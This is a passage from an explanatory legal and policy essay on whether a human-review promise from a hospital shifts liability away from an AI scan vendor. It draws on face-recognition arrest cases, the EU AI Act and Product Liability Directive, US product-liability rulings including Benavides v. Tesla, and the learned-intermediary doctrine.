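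The hospital can get a quicker answer by planting errors. It takes old scans with confirmed tumours, attaches draft reports that wrongly list them as normal, and mixes them into the radiologists' ordinary work, withdrawing each one before a report goes out. Airport security tests its screeners similarly, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If radiologists catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%, so between 10 and 34 of the model's 100 yearly misses would get through. Although that range is wide, the test gives much better evidence than a letter promising oversight.

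### Police rules that a face match is only a lead

American police have tested a promise of human review in their use of face-recognition software. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces, even when the suspect is not in it. Many departments therefore have a rule that a match is only a lead, and that officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

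The rule has not always held. Police in Florence, Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio alleges that department policy allowed face recognition matches only as leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective continue, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. A second reviewer, here whoever approves the warrant, can do little to catch an error without knowing how much of the evidence came from AI.

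Other suits make similar allegations:

- A man named Dillon told police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida that he had been more than 300 miles away from the crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that a face match was the key evidence they used against his alibi.
- US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police had no corroborating evidence, as McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports.
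- Police in Reno, Nevada arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face, a case that Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, describes. Because the casino ran the system, any promise it had made to its vendor about careful review would not have bound the police.

CBS News put the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology at "over a dozen" in June 2026. The true number is probably higher, since some people never learn that software picked them out. These arrests show that the rule can fail, but not how often, because nobody has a good count of the matches that officers checked and rejected.

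The best-known settlement came in June 2024, when Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested for stealing watches. Facial recognition software had matched a security image to his old driving licence photo, and a witness had then picked him out of a photo line-up. The line-up wasn't independent evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the thief and the witness was likely to pick him for the same reason. The settlement therefore bars arrests based only on a match, or only on a match followed by a line-up.

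That promise is more useful than "we will verify every match" because it specifies a check that does not count. The hospital could similarly promise not to count a second radiologist's reading as independent if that radiologist has seen the model's draft.

### Whether oversight rules make bad tools acceptable

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they do harm. In his view, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting when an algorithm is wrong. The policies still reassure officials and the public, so agencies adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have had to reject or fix, and can blame front-line staff when the tools fail. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight.

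The hospital's letter fits this argument well, since the promised review persuaded the vendor to sell. If the radiologists catch only 40% of the model's misses, their review doesn't make the model safe enough.

The experiments support the first step of the argument well, at least for wrong advice that is hard to check. The second step is harder to prove, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have rejected without the policy. A police department with no rule about leads might have bought the same software and made more wrongful arrests.

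Defenders of human review reply that well-designed review works, and MASAI is their strongest example. In that trial, the AI sorted mammograms by risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Green's position is consistent with this, since he would require evidence like the MASAI trial. His argument counts against an untested promise like the one the scan vendor has.

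In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, slowing a process down, giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and being someone to hold accountable. Each role needs a different design. A radiologist who must correct errors needs time and an independent view of the scan, whereas one who is there to be accountable needs only to sign, and may be blamed for an error because they were the nearest human. Tesla relies on an attentive driver both to correct errors and to take over in an emergency, with only seconds to do either.

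The vendor can use this list to ask which role the hospital's "review" is meant to fill.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and divides the duty between vendor and buyer. Article 14 requires the vendor (the "provider" in the Act) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to identify which oversight measures to build in and which to leave to the buyer. Article 26(2) requires the buyer (the "deployer") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

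The hospital's promise to supervise would therefore add little in Europe, where Article 26 would already require supervision. The promise also would not release the vendor from its duties under Article 14. If the interface shows the draft before the image and lets the user approve it with a single click, the vendor would have to defend that design.

Article 14 also requires vendors to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act mentions this bias only in the vendor's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this does not match the causes of the problem, because the vendor controls the interface and instructions but the hospital controls workload, staffing and training. They think it plausible that courts will read a similar duty into Article 26. They also see a considerable risk that vendors will only warn overseers about the bias,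 and argue that the Act should require measures that reduce it. The trial in Pakistan supports them, since 20 hours of training did not protect those doctors.

Article 14(5) is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the buyer acts on it. But where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police and border authorities, so it may not cover the kind of use that led to the American arrests.

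As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin in August 2026 for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a vendor has to check which date currently applies to its product.

Even once the duties apply, breaches will be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because a careful radiologist can miss a tumour too. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamp on each decision. A log of four-second approvals would be evidence against the hospital, and could also be evidence against a vendor that had access to the log and kept supplying the model.

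## Which duties to injured people stay with the vendor

A radiologist who approves an AI model's wrong draft report within four seconds has broken the hospital's promise to review every scan. If the patient then sues the vendor, the vendor will blame the hospital rather than the model. American manufacturers have made the same argument about car dealers, factory owners and drivers for more than sixty years. Courts have often rejected it when the manufacturer could have made the product itself safer, but New York accepts a version of it when a knowledgeable buyer turns down a safety feature.

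### A dealer's work on a Ford

Chester Vandermark bought a new Ford in California in October 1958. About six weeks later he lost control of it on a freeway and hit a light post, and he and his sister were seriously hurt. Their expert thought a fault in the brake system had caused the brakes to engage on their own. Ford argued that nobody had shown the car was defective when it left Ford's control. The car had passed through two other dealers before it reached Maywood Bell, the dealer that sold it, and Maywood Bell had removed the power steering unit. Ford relied on its dealers to make the final inspections and adjustments.

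Traynor (1964), in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co*, wrote for the California Supreme Court that Ford "cannot delegate its duty" to deliver cars free from dangerous defects. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty. Ford could leave the final checks to its dealer, but it was still liable to the injured driver even if the defect resulted from something the dealer did or failed to do.

The dealer made a similar argument, relying on its contract with Vandermark, which limited its obligations to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. Traynor held that this limit was "immaterial" to a tort claim. He saw no injustice to the dealer and the manufacturer, because they could adjust the cost between themselves in their continuing business. The hospital's promise to cover any claim is that kind of adjustment.

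The rule still applies in California. The law firm Severson describes a later appeal in which a motorcyclist said a Yamaha dealer had fitted his throttle badly. The jury had found for Yamaha's US distributor, and the appeal court reversed because the trial judge had refused to tell jurors that the distributor was liable for its dealer's negligent assembly.

*Vandermark* only partly supports the patient's claim, because a dealer finishes and sells the manufacturer's product, whereas the hospital is a customer. The case fits best if the vendor leaves part of the product for the hospital to complete, such as by letting the hospital's IT staff set how suspicious a shadow must look before the model flags it. The radiologist's review is a safeguard that the buyer was supposed to add, so the patient needs a case about that kind of safeguard.

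### The punch press without a guard

John Bexiga was 18 and still in high school when he took a night job at a New Jersey factory. In June 1966 his foreman put him on a ten-ton punch press he had never used before. He placed metal discs under the ram by hand and pressed a pedal to bring it down, about 270 times in 40 minutes. Then he reached back to straighten a disc as his foot moved to the pedal, and the ram crushed his right hand.

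Havir, which made the press, had sold it with nothing to protect the operator's hands. It had some reason to expect the factory to add a guard, because the trade customarily left guards to the purchaser and a New Jersey statute required factory owners to fit them. But an engineer testified for Bexiga that purchasers "almost never" added them.

The lower courts dismissed *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp*, but Proctor (1972) wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court that a jury should hear the case. If a machine needs a safety device and the manufacturer can feasibly install one, expecting someone else to install it does not protect the manufacturer from liability. The court was unwilling to leave the matter to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". The factory's own legal duty also did not settle whether Havir had been negligent.

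Unlike Havir, the scan vendor has a signed letter promising a specific safeguard. The letter could help the vendor defend against a negligence claim, where the jury would ask whether it should have foreseen that the review would fail. The letter would help much less against a strict liability claim, because the jury would ask whether the vendor could have built a safeguard into the product.

Proctor accepted that Havir could not reasonably supply every gate and guardrail, because these had to suit the particular job. But Havir could have fitted two start buttons, spaced so that the operator had to press them with both hands, keeping both out from under the ram. The engineer said that the buttons would suit any normal use and that manufacturers already put them on larger presses.

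For the scan reader, software that withholds the draft until the radiologist has recorded a reading is the equivalent of the two buttons, since it would work in any hospital. Staffing is more like the gates, because only the hospital can decide how many radiologists are on shift. By this reasoning, the vendor remains responsible for how its software presents a draft, even if the hospital is responsible for giving its radiologists enough time to check it.

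The court also refused to let Havir blame Bexiga for his slip, because safety devices are meant to guard against such slips. The patient's lawyers could make the same point about a tired radiologist who clicks through a draft. The vendor could respond that Havir may have been the only company Bexiga could sue for full damages, since workers' compensation laws usually prevent employees from suing their employers. The patient can sue the hospital for malpractice, so a court has less reason to worry that she will go uncompensated without the vendor.

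### Why a warning does not make up for an unsafe design

In Bexiga's case, the jury was to consider the lack of a warning only if it first found the design acceptable. The Restatement (Third) of Torts similarly puts design first. A manufacturer should adopt a safer design if it is reasonable and would remove a risk that a warning would largely leave in place.

A Texas case from 1998, *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez*, shows how strict this can be. A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, ignoring a prominent label on the tyre that warned against this, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, because there was evidence that a different bead (the reinforced edge that grips the wheel) would have prevented the explosion and that competitors already used one.

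A warning works only if someone reads it, remembers it and acts on it at the right moment. The scan vendor could print "may miss small tumours" above every draft, but radiologists would soon stop noticing it, and the patient would never see it. Rules about expert buyers determine whether the vendor met its separate duty to warn by telling the hospital.

Some warnings are still useful. If nobody knows how to make a model that finds a certain kind of tumour, no design change will remove the risk of missing it, and a warning may be the best the vendor can do. A safer design must also be reasonable. The vendor could argue that recording a reading first would leave scans waiting for weeks, and a jury might agree.

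### Safety equipment that the buyer turned down

The American rule most helpful to the vendor comes from *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. Concetta Scarangella, a school bus driver, was badly injured in the bus yard when a colleague reversed a bus into her. The manufacturer had offered her employer an alarm that sounded whenever a bus went into reverse. The employer's president, Kevin Clifford, had worked there for over 30 years and knew about the alarm. He chose not to buy it because "it screams", the yard was in a residential area, and the neighbours were already complaining about noise. He told drivers to take care and use the horn instead.

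The court held that the missing alarm did not make the bus defective. Pigott (2009), in *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc*, quotes the three conditions for this exception, which are roughly:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the safety feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
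3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature in its own planned use.

The exception strongly favours vendors because it does not require the buyer's substitute to work. Scarangella testified that she heard no horn, and DiFiore later observed in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* that although the employer had obviously failed to manage the risk, the manufacturer was excused.

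Later cases show that a manufacturer can lose this protection if the buyer did not know about the option. In a 2021 appeal in the New York courts, an employer testified that he "didn't know" he could have bought a backup alarm for his truck, which raised doubt about whether the exception applied.

The product may also be too dangerous in ordinary use. Samuel Passante, a warehouse worker, fell when a truck pulled away while he was standing on a dock leveler, a ramp that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck. His employer had declined to buy a device that locks trucks to the dock. The manufacturer's sales brochure called the gap the "Danger Zone" and described trucks creeping forward even with their brakes set and wheels chocked. Pigott relied on the brochure in holding that the sellers had not shown that the leveler was reasonably safe in normal use without the lock.

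Judge Smith dissented, arguing that the majority had overruled *Scarangella* without admitting it. In his view, a manufacturer needs to show only that a normal, reasonably safe use exists, and the buyer can then decide whether its own use fits that description. He also noted that even the cheapest lock would have added more than 50% to the price.

The 2019 *Fasolas* case concerned whether a buyer can make this choice for strangers. Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader for two days and died when a small tree came through its open cab. The rental company had bought the loader without an optional door kit costing $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded his estate $1 million, and a lower appeal court held that the *Scarangella* exception could never apply to a product sold to a rental company. DiFiore disagreed, because a rental company may know its customers and can control who gets a machine and for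 what job. The court ordered a new trial on Bobcat's liability without deciding whether Bobcat met the exception's conditions. Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the manufacturer's duty was non-delegable and that the rental company's knowledge did not protect a renter who had never been told what it knew.

Suppose the scan vendor offers the hospital a mode that hides the draft until the radiologist records a reading, and the hospital declines it to save time. After *Fasolas*, the vendor does not automatically lose just because the risk falls on patients rather than on the managers who declined the mode. The managers know their staff and backlog better than the vendor does. But they know radiology in general, not this model, so the vendor would have to give them its test results before it could call them thoroughly knowledgeable.

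Those results could then count against the vendor on the question of ordinary use. If the vendor's tests show that the model misses tumours on everyday scans and that radiologists rarely catch the misses without the safer mode, the test report would hurt the vendor's case in the same way as the dock leveler brochure. The vendor would do better under Smith's reading, since the model probably has some safe use, such as giving a second opinion on scans that a radiologist has already reported. Courts have good reason to be wary of Smith's test, because a general-purpose AI model would pass it almost every time.

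The hospital's letter does not qualify for the exception, because the hospital never turned down a safety feature. It promised to supply its own safeguard, which is what Havir expected of the factory. To use the exception, the vendor would have to build the safer mode, offer it, and keep a record of why the hospital refused. Even then, the vendor would be protected only against the design claim, and only in New York or a state with a similar rule. Passante's claim that the warnings were inadequate went ahead separately.

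### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed. Off the highway, Autopilot held the car to 45 miles per hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case with a third-party victim.

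Tesla argued that McGee was supposed to be supervising the car. In a statement reported by Fortune (2025), it said the crash "was caused by a distracted driver" and had nothing to do with Autopilot. Tesla had good evidence, much of which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car displayed a message each time Autopilot's steering came on, telling the driver to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. McGee accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The plaintiffs did not dispute that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

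The plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew how badly this supervision was working. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of owning the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's systems recorded this, but Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

The car's behaviour also hurt Tesla's case. It detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee or brake. The two sides disagreed over whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. After investigating a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers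 limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom sent the design and warning claims to trial and dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she rejected Tesla's main argument because McGee's admission that he drove carelessly did not require a jury to put all the blame on him, especially since he had testified that he "expected Autopilot to avoid the collision". The warning claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

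The jury returned its verdict in August 2025. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million. McGee, who bore the rest of the fault, had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it.

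Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. With that cut, the punitive damages would be about $128 million, and Tesla would still owe roughly $170 million in total.

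The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, makes the fullest case for reversal so far from outside Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that the car needed geofencing to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. Braking for hazards outside the lane might also make cars stop for things that are not there and cause rear-end collisions. The Chamber warns that manufacturers will add no safety technologies if adding one obliges them to add several more.

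The point about braking is serious, because Florida law judges a design by what was known when the manufacturer made the product. The argument is weaker against geofencing. Tesla had already decided which roads were suitable, and the car could apparently tell types of road apart, since its software applied a lower speed limit off the highway. Industry custom is not a complete answer either, at least if the Florida courts see it as the New Jersey court did in Bexiga's case.

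### How far the Tesla verdict reaches

The verdict decides what Tesla owes these plaintiffs, but other courts do not have to follow it. Jurors do not explain their reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight they gave to the 23 strikeouts, the missing geofence or the name "Autopilot". Two other juries, both in California, cleared Tesla in 2023 in trials over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot.

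In her February 2026 order, Bloom also concluded that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on this evidence. Her ruling that the claims could go to trial may persuade other judges but does not bind them. A published Eleventh Circuit decision on the law would bind federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, although Florida's state courts have the final say on Florida law.

The case shows that a jury may hold the scan vendor partly liable to a third party even if the operator accepted the job of supervising, failed at it and admitted the failure. This is more likely if the vendor has logs of four-second approvals, which would put it in much the same position as Tesla with its record of strikeouts. Logs of careful reviews would give it a far better defence.

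### Whether an AI model counts as a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. A car is a product, and Bloom's rulings of 2025 and 2026 treated Autopilot as part of the car's design. A model that the hospital reaches over the internet is harder to classify. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property sold or distributed for use, but other things also count when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

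Courts have long distinguished between an object and the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The federal Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

The decision closest to the hospital's case favours the vendor. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk-scoring tool that New Jersey courts used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, after a man released under that system allegedly killed her son. The federal Third Circuit held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey's statute, because it was neither tangible property nor distributed like it, and because the information and guidance it gave were not a product. The scan vendor could argue that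 its draft report is also guidance for a professional who makes the decision.

In May 2025 a Florida federal judge, Anne Conway, took a different approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI chatbot app, died by suicide. Conway let product liability claims go forward over defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

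Conway's distinction would probably help the patient with part of her claim. A screen that lets a radiologist approve a draft without opening the image is a feature of the software. The sentence "no abnormality seen" is harder to classify, because it is both information and the output the vendor designed the model to produce. A patient's lawyer would be wise to build the case around the screen and add a negligence claim, which does not depend on whether the model is a product.

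### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled most of this by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and Article 4 defines software as a product. Under the recitals, this includes AI systems, whether users run them on a device or access them over the internet. The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

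Two of its rules bear directly on the hospital's letter. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act or omission does not reduce a vendor's liability, even if it also contributed to the damage. Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude the vendor's liability to the injured person. The 1985 directive contained both rules, but they now clearly apply to software.

Suppose the patient loses €900,000 because the model missed her tumour and the radiologist approved the draft. If a court divided the loss as the Florida jury did, the vendor would pay about €300,000. Under the directive, if the model was defective, she can claim the whole €900,000 from the vendor, which can then try to recover the hospital's share. The vendor owes her less only if she, or someone she is responsible for, was also at fault.

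The injured person still has to show that the model was defective. Under Article 7, this means that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The vendor could argue that people expect a radiologist to check the draft, and that a model used that way is safe enough. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which according to the recitals includes, for example, a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. The recitals add that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

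The directive also makes her case easier to prove. Article 9 lets a court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented a plausible claim. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. A screen design that broke the AI Act's oversight requirements could arguably trigger this presumption.

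Article 11 lists the vendor's defences, and a buyer's agreement to supervise is not among them. A vendor can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would not help the scan vendor, which had already found the missed tumours in its own tests. A vendor can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was a software update, or the lack of a necessary one, within the vendor's control.

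People can claim compensation under the directive only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Someone who loses only money, or a job offer because of a biased hiring tool, has to claim under another law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

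Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state is late, a patient there cannot sue a private vendor under the directive, because directives do not directly bind private parties. She would have to rely on the older national rules. A few details can also vary between countries, such as whether a state uses Article 18 to deny the defence about undiscoverable defects in some circumstances. A scan reader that the vendor placed on the market before the deadline generally stays under the 1985 rules, where the status of software was never fully settled.

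### Does a human in the loop shield the vendor?

Charlotte Tschider doubts that existing tort law will reach AI companies very often. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, she points out that people at the developer choose the data, design the system, and decide how to test and tune it. An injured person sees none of those choices, so the radiologist or driver who was present when things went wrong becomes the obvious one to blame. Licences between the developer, the buyer and the user further separate the developer from the harm, and limit what an injured person can recover from the developer. Tschider would therefore reframe liability around the people outside the loop, through a new regulatory scheme.

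Much of Tesla's experience with crash lawsuits supports her. Before the Florida trial, Fortune reported that these suits were often dismissed or settled and rarely reached a jury trial. Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021 and won more than four years later, in a case with unusually detailed records of the driver's behaviour. Even then, blaming the driver spared Tesla two-thirds of the compensatory damages.

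However, the defence did not fully protect Tesla in the Florida case, and the reasons were mostly not specific to AI. Once the plaintiffs had the car's records and Tesla's manual, they could show the jury what people other than the driver had decided. The court in Bexiga's case had used similar reasoning about a machine with no software.

The defence is probably stronger in a hospital than in a car. A radiologist is a licensed professional with a duty to the patient and, in theory, enough time to disagree with the draft, whereas McGee had a few seconds. If an American court also follows *Rodgers* and treats the draft as mere guidance, the patient might recover from the hospital and get nothing from the vendor. Tschider's argument seems right about such cases.

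It applies less well to Europe under the new directive. A vendor there can still use the radiologist's review to argue that its model was safe enough. But once a court finds the model defective, the radiologist's mistake no longer reduces what the vendor owes the patient.

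## When warning an expert buyer is enough

The scan vendor warned the hospital, but not the patient, about the missed tumours. American law sometimes lets a seller warn an expert instead of the person at risk. The best-known such rule comes from medicine, and courts have developed similar ones for refrigerants, ski bindings and asbestos.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

In 1955 Sterling Drug began promoting chloroquine, a malaria drug, to doctors as a treatment for arthritis. Chloroquine collects in the pigment of the eye and can damage sight, as the court explained in *Krug v. Sterling Drug*, one of several lawsuits over the drug. In an earlier suit, *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), Sterling argued that it did not need to warn anyone about a reaction that only a few unusually susceptible patients would have. The federal Eighth Circuit rejected this argument and ruled for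 the patient, Cornish. It described the doctor as a "learned intermediary" between manufacturer and patient, and reasoned that a doctor who knows about a side effect and its early symptoms has a good chance of preventing the injury. *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (O'Hern, 1999) credits this decision with coining the phrase "learned intermediary".

Although Sterling lost that case, manufacturers now use the phrase to defend themselves. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug, or of many medical devices, must warn the doctor but not the patient. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), which O'Hern quotes, Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the usual reason, that prescription drugs are complex and the doctor's choice is "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Groban (2024)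 adds that patients who receive technical warnings without a doctor's help may refuse a treatment they need.

The doctrine settles only whom the manufacturer must warn. The patient can still sue the manufacturer if its warning to the doctor is inadequate, or the doctor if he fails to pass on an adequate one. The doctrine does not cover design claims, and O'Hern notes that New Jersey's courts have refused to give drug makers blanket immunity from them. A full warning to the right people at the hospital could therefore defeat the patient's argument that the vendor should have warned her, but she could still sue the vendor over its screen design or the radiologist for malpractice.

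The vendor may not have warned the right people. Under the Restatement (Third), warnings should go to health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". The vendor discussed the missed tumours with the hospital's managers, who do not read scans. The radiologist on duty could catch a tumour the software missed but may never have seen the correspondence. The vendor could fix this cheaply by including its test results in the radiologists' training and in the software.

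The warning also has to be specific. Manufacturers do not have to tell doctors about risks that the medical community already knows, and by now most radiologists know that AI misses some tumours. They would not know that this version tends to miss small tumours behind the heart unless the vendor told them.

### When no doctor weighs the risk

Courts have made exceptions where the reasons for trusting the doctor did not apply, the earliest being for mass vaccination. According to the LSU Law Center's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense*, the plaintiff in *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968) caught polio after receiving a vaccine in a national campaign. The federal Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer had to warn him or "make adequate provision for his being warned", because no doctor at such clinics considered whether the vaccine suited each person.

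*Reyes* extended this to an ordinary public clinic. A nurse in Texas gave the oral polio vaccine to Anita Reyes, who was eight months old and soon developed polio. The nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet describing the risk but did not pass the warning on. Anita's mother had signed a form that released the state from liability and did not mention the risk. The Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against Wyeth, which had reason to know that clinics gave out its vaccine in this way. The decision made vaccine makers fear similar suits, and that fear shaped the federal swine flu programme two years later.

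The nurse in *Reyes* was a health professional who was present and had read the warning, but no one at the clinic weighed the risk for that child. A radiologist who approves each draft within four seconds is more like that nurse than like the doctor Wisdom described. The Restatement (Third) requires the manufacturer to warn the patient directly if it "knows or has reason to know" that her health-care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk. A vendor that can see the approval times in its logs would find it hard to deny that it had reason to know.

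A second exception concerns advertising. The New Jersey Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that a company that advertises a prescription drug to patients can owe them a warning too. The case concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of a woman's arm. According to the women who sued, Wyeth promoted it from 1991 on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning any danger, including the pain and scarring that removal could cause.

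O'Hern examined the assumptions behind the doctrine and found that advertising undermined nearly all of them. Courts had been reluctant to interfere between doctor and patient, but the advertisements already did so by encouraging women to ask for Norplant by name. Courts had also thought that manufacturers could not reach patients, yet drug companies spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998. The old image of a doctor who decides everything was out of date, because the law required informed consent and doctors had little time to explain risks. In a 1997 survey, only a third of patients said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects of drugs they were taking. O'Hern conceded only that the subject might still be too complex for patients. He also gave manufacturers some protection, since New Jersey courts presume a warning is adequate if it complies with federal drug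 rules.

Few courts have followed the New Jersey ruling. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, reached the opposite result on Norplant in the same year. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm that defends manufacturers, still described the New Jersey ruling as the only one of its kind, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt such an exception in 2012. The ruling poses little risk to a scan vendor that deals only with hospitals. But if the vendor ran advertisements urging patients to ask for "AI-checked" X-rays, a patient in New Jersey would have a good argument that the vendor owed her a warning.

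### Proving that a stronger warning would have helped

A patient who shows that the warning was inadequate must also show that a better one would have prevented her injury. Michelle Himes had severe depression that at least nine drugs had failed to relieve, and her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She says that he warned her only about short-term memory loss and that the treatment left her with permanent amnesia and brain damage. Somatics, which made the device, argued that a stronger warning would not have prevented her injuries, because the doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway.

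The California Supreme Court rejected that argument. Himes could succeed by proving that her doctor would have passed on the stronger warning, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment even though he still recommended it. Her own testimony about what she would have done does not settle the matter. A jury should also consider how ill she was, what alternatives remained and how well established the treatment was, and these factors may help Somatics. Groban cautioned that other states may require different proof.

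The scan patient could not easily prove causation this way. Radiologists rarely meet the people whose X-rays they read, and nobody asked her whether she wanted a model to draft the report. Her better argument is that a specific warning would have made the radiologist look behind the heart. Groban left open whether a patient can prove causation in ways Himes did not propose.

The vendor could reply that someone who approves drafts in four seconds would have ignored any warning. Somatics similarly argued that the doctor had never read the material it sent him, and the court did not decide whether that would defeat the claim. If courts accept this reply, careless review would help the vendor against a warning claim, but it would also strengthen the patient's argument that the vendor should have designed the software to prevent it.

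### Buyers who already know the danger

Outside medicine, much of the law on expert buyers starts from section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, a supplier is liable for harm if it knows or should know that its product is likely to be dangerous, has no reason to believe users will realise this, and does not take reasonable care to inform them. A supplier with good reason to think users already know of the danger can therefore give them less warning.

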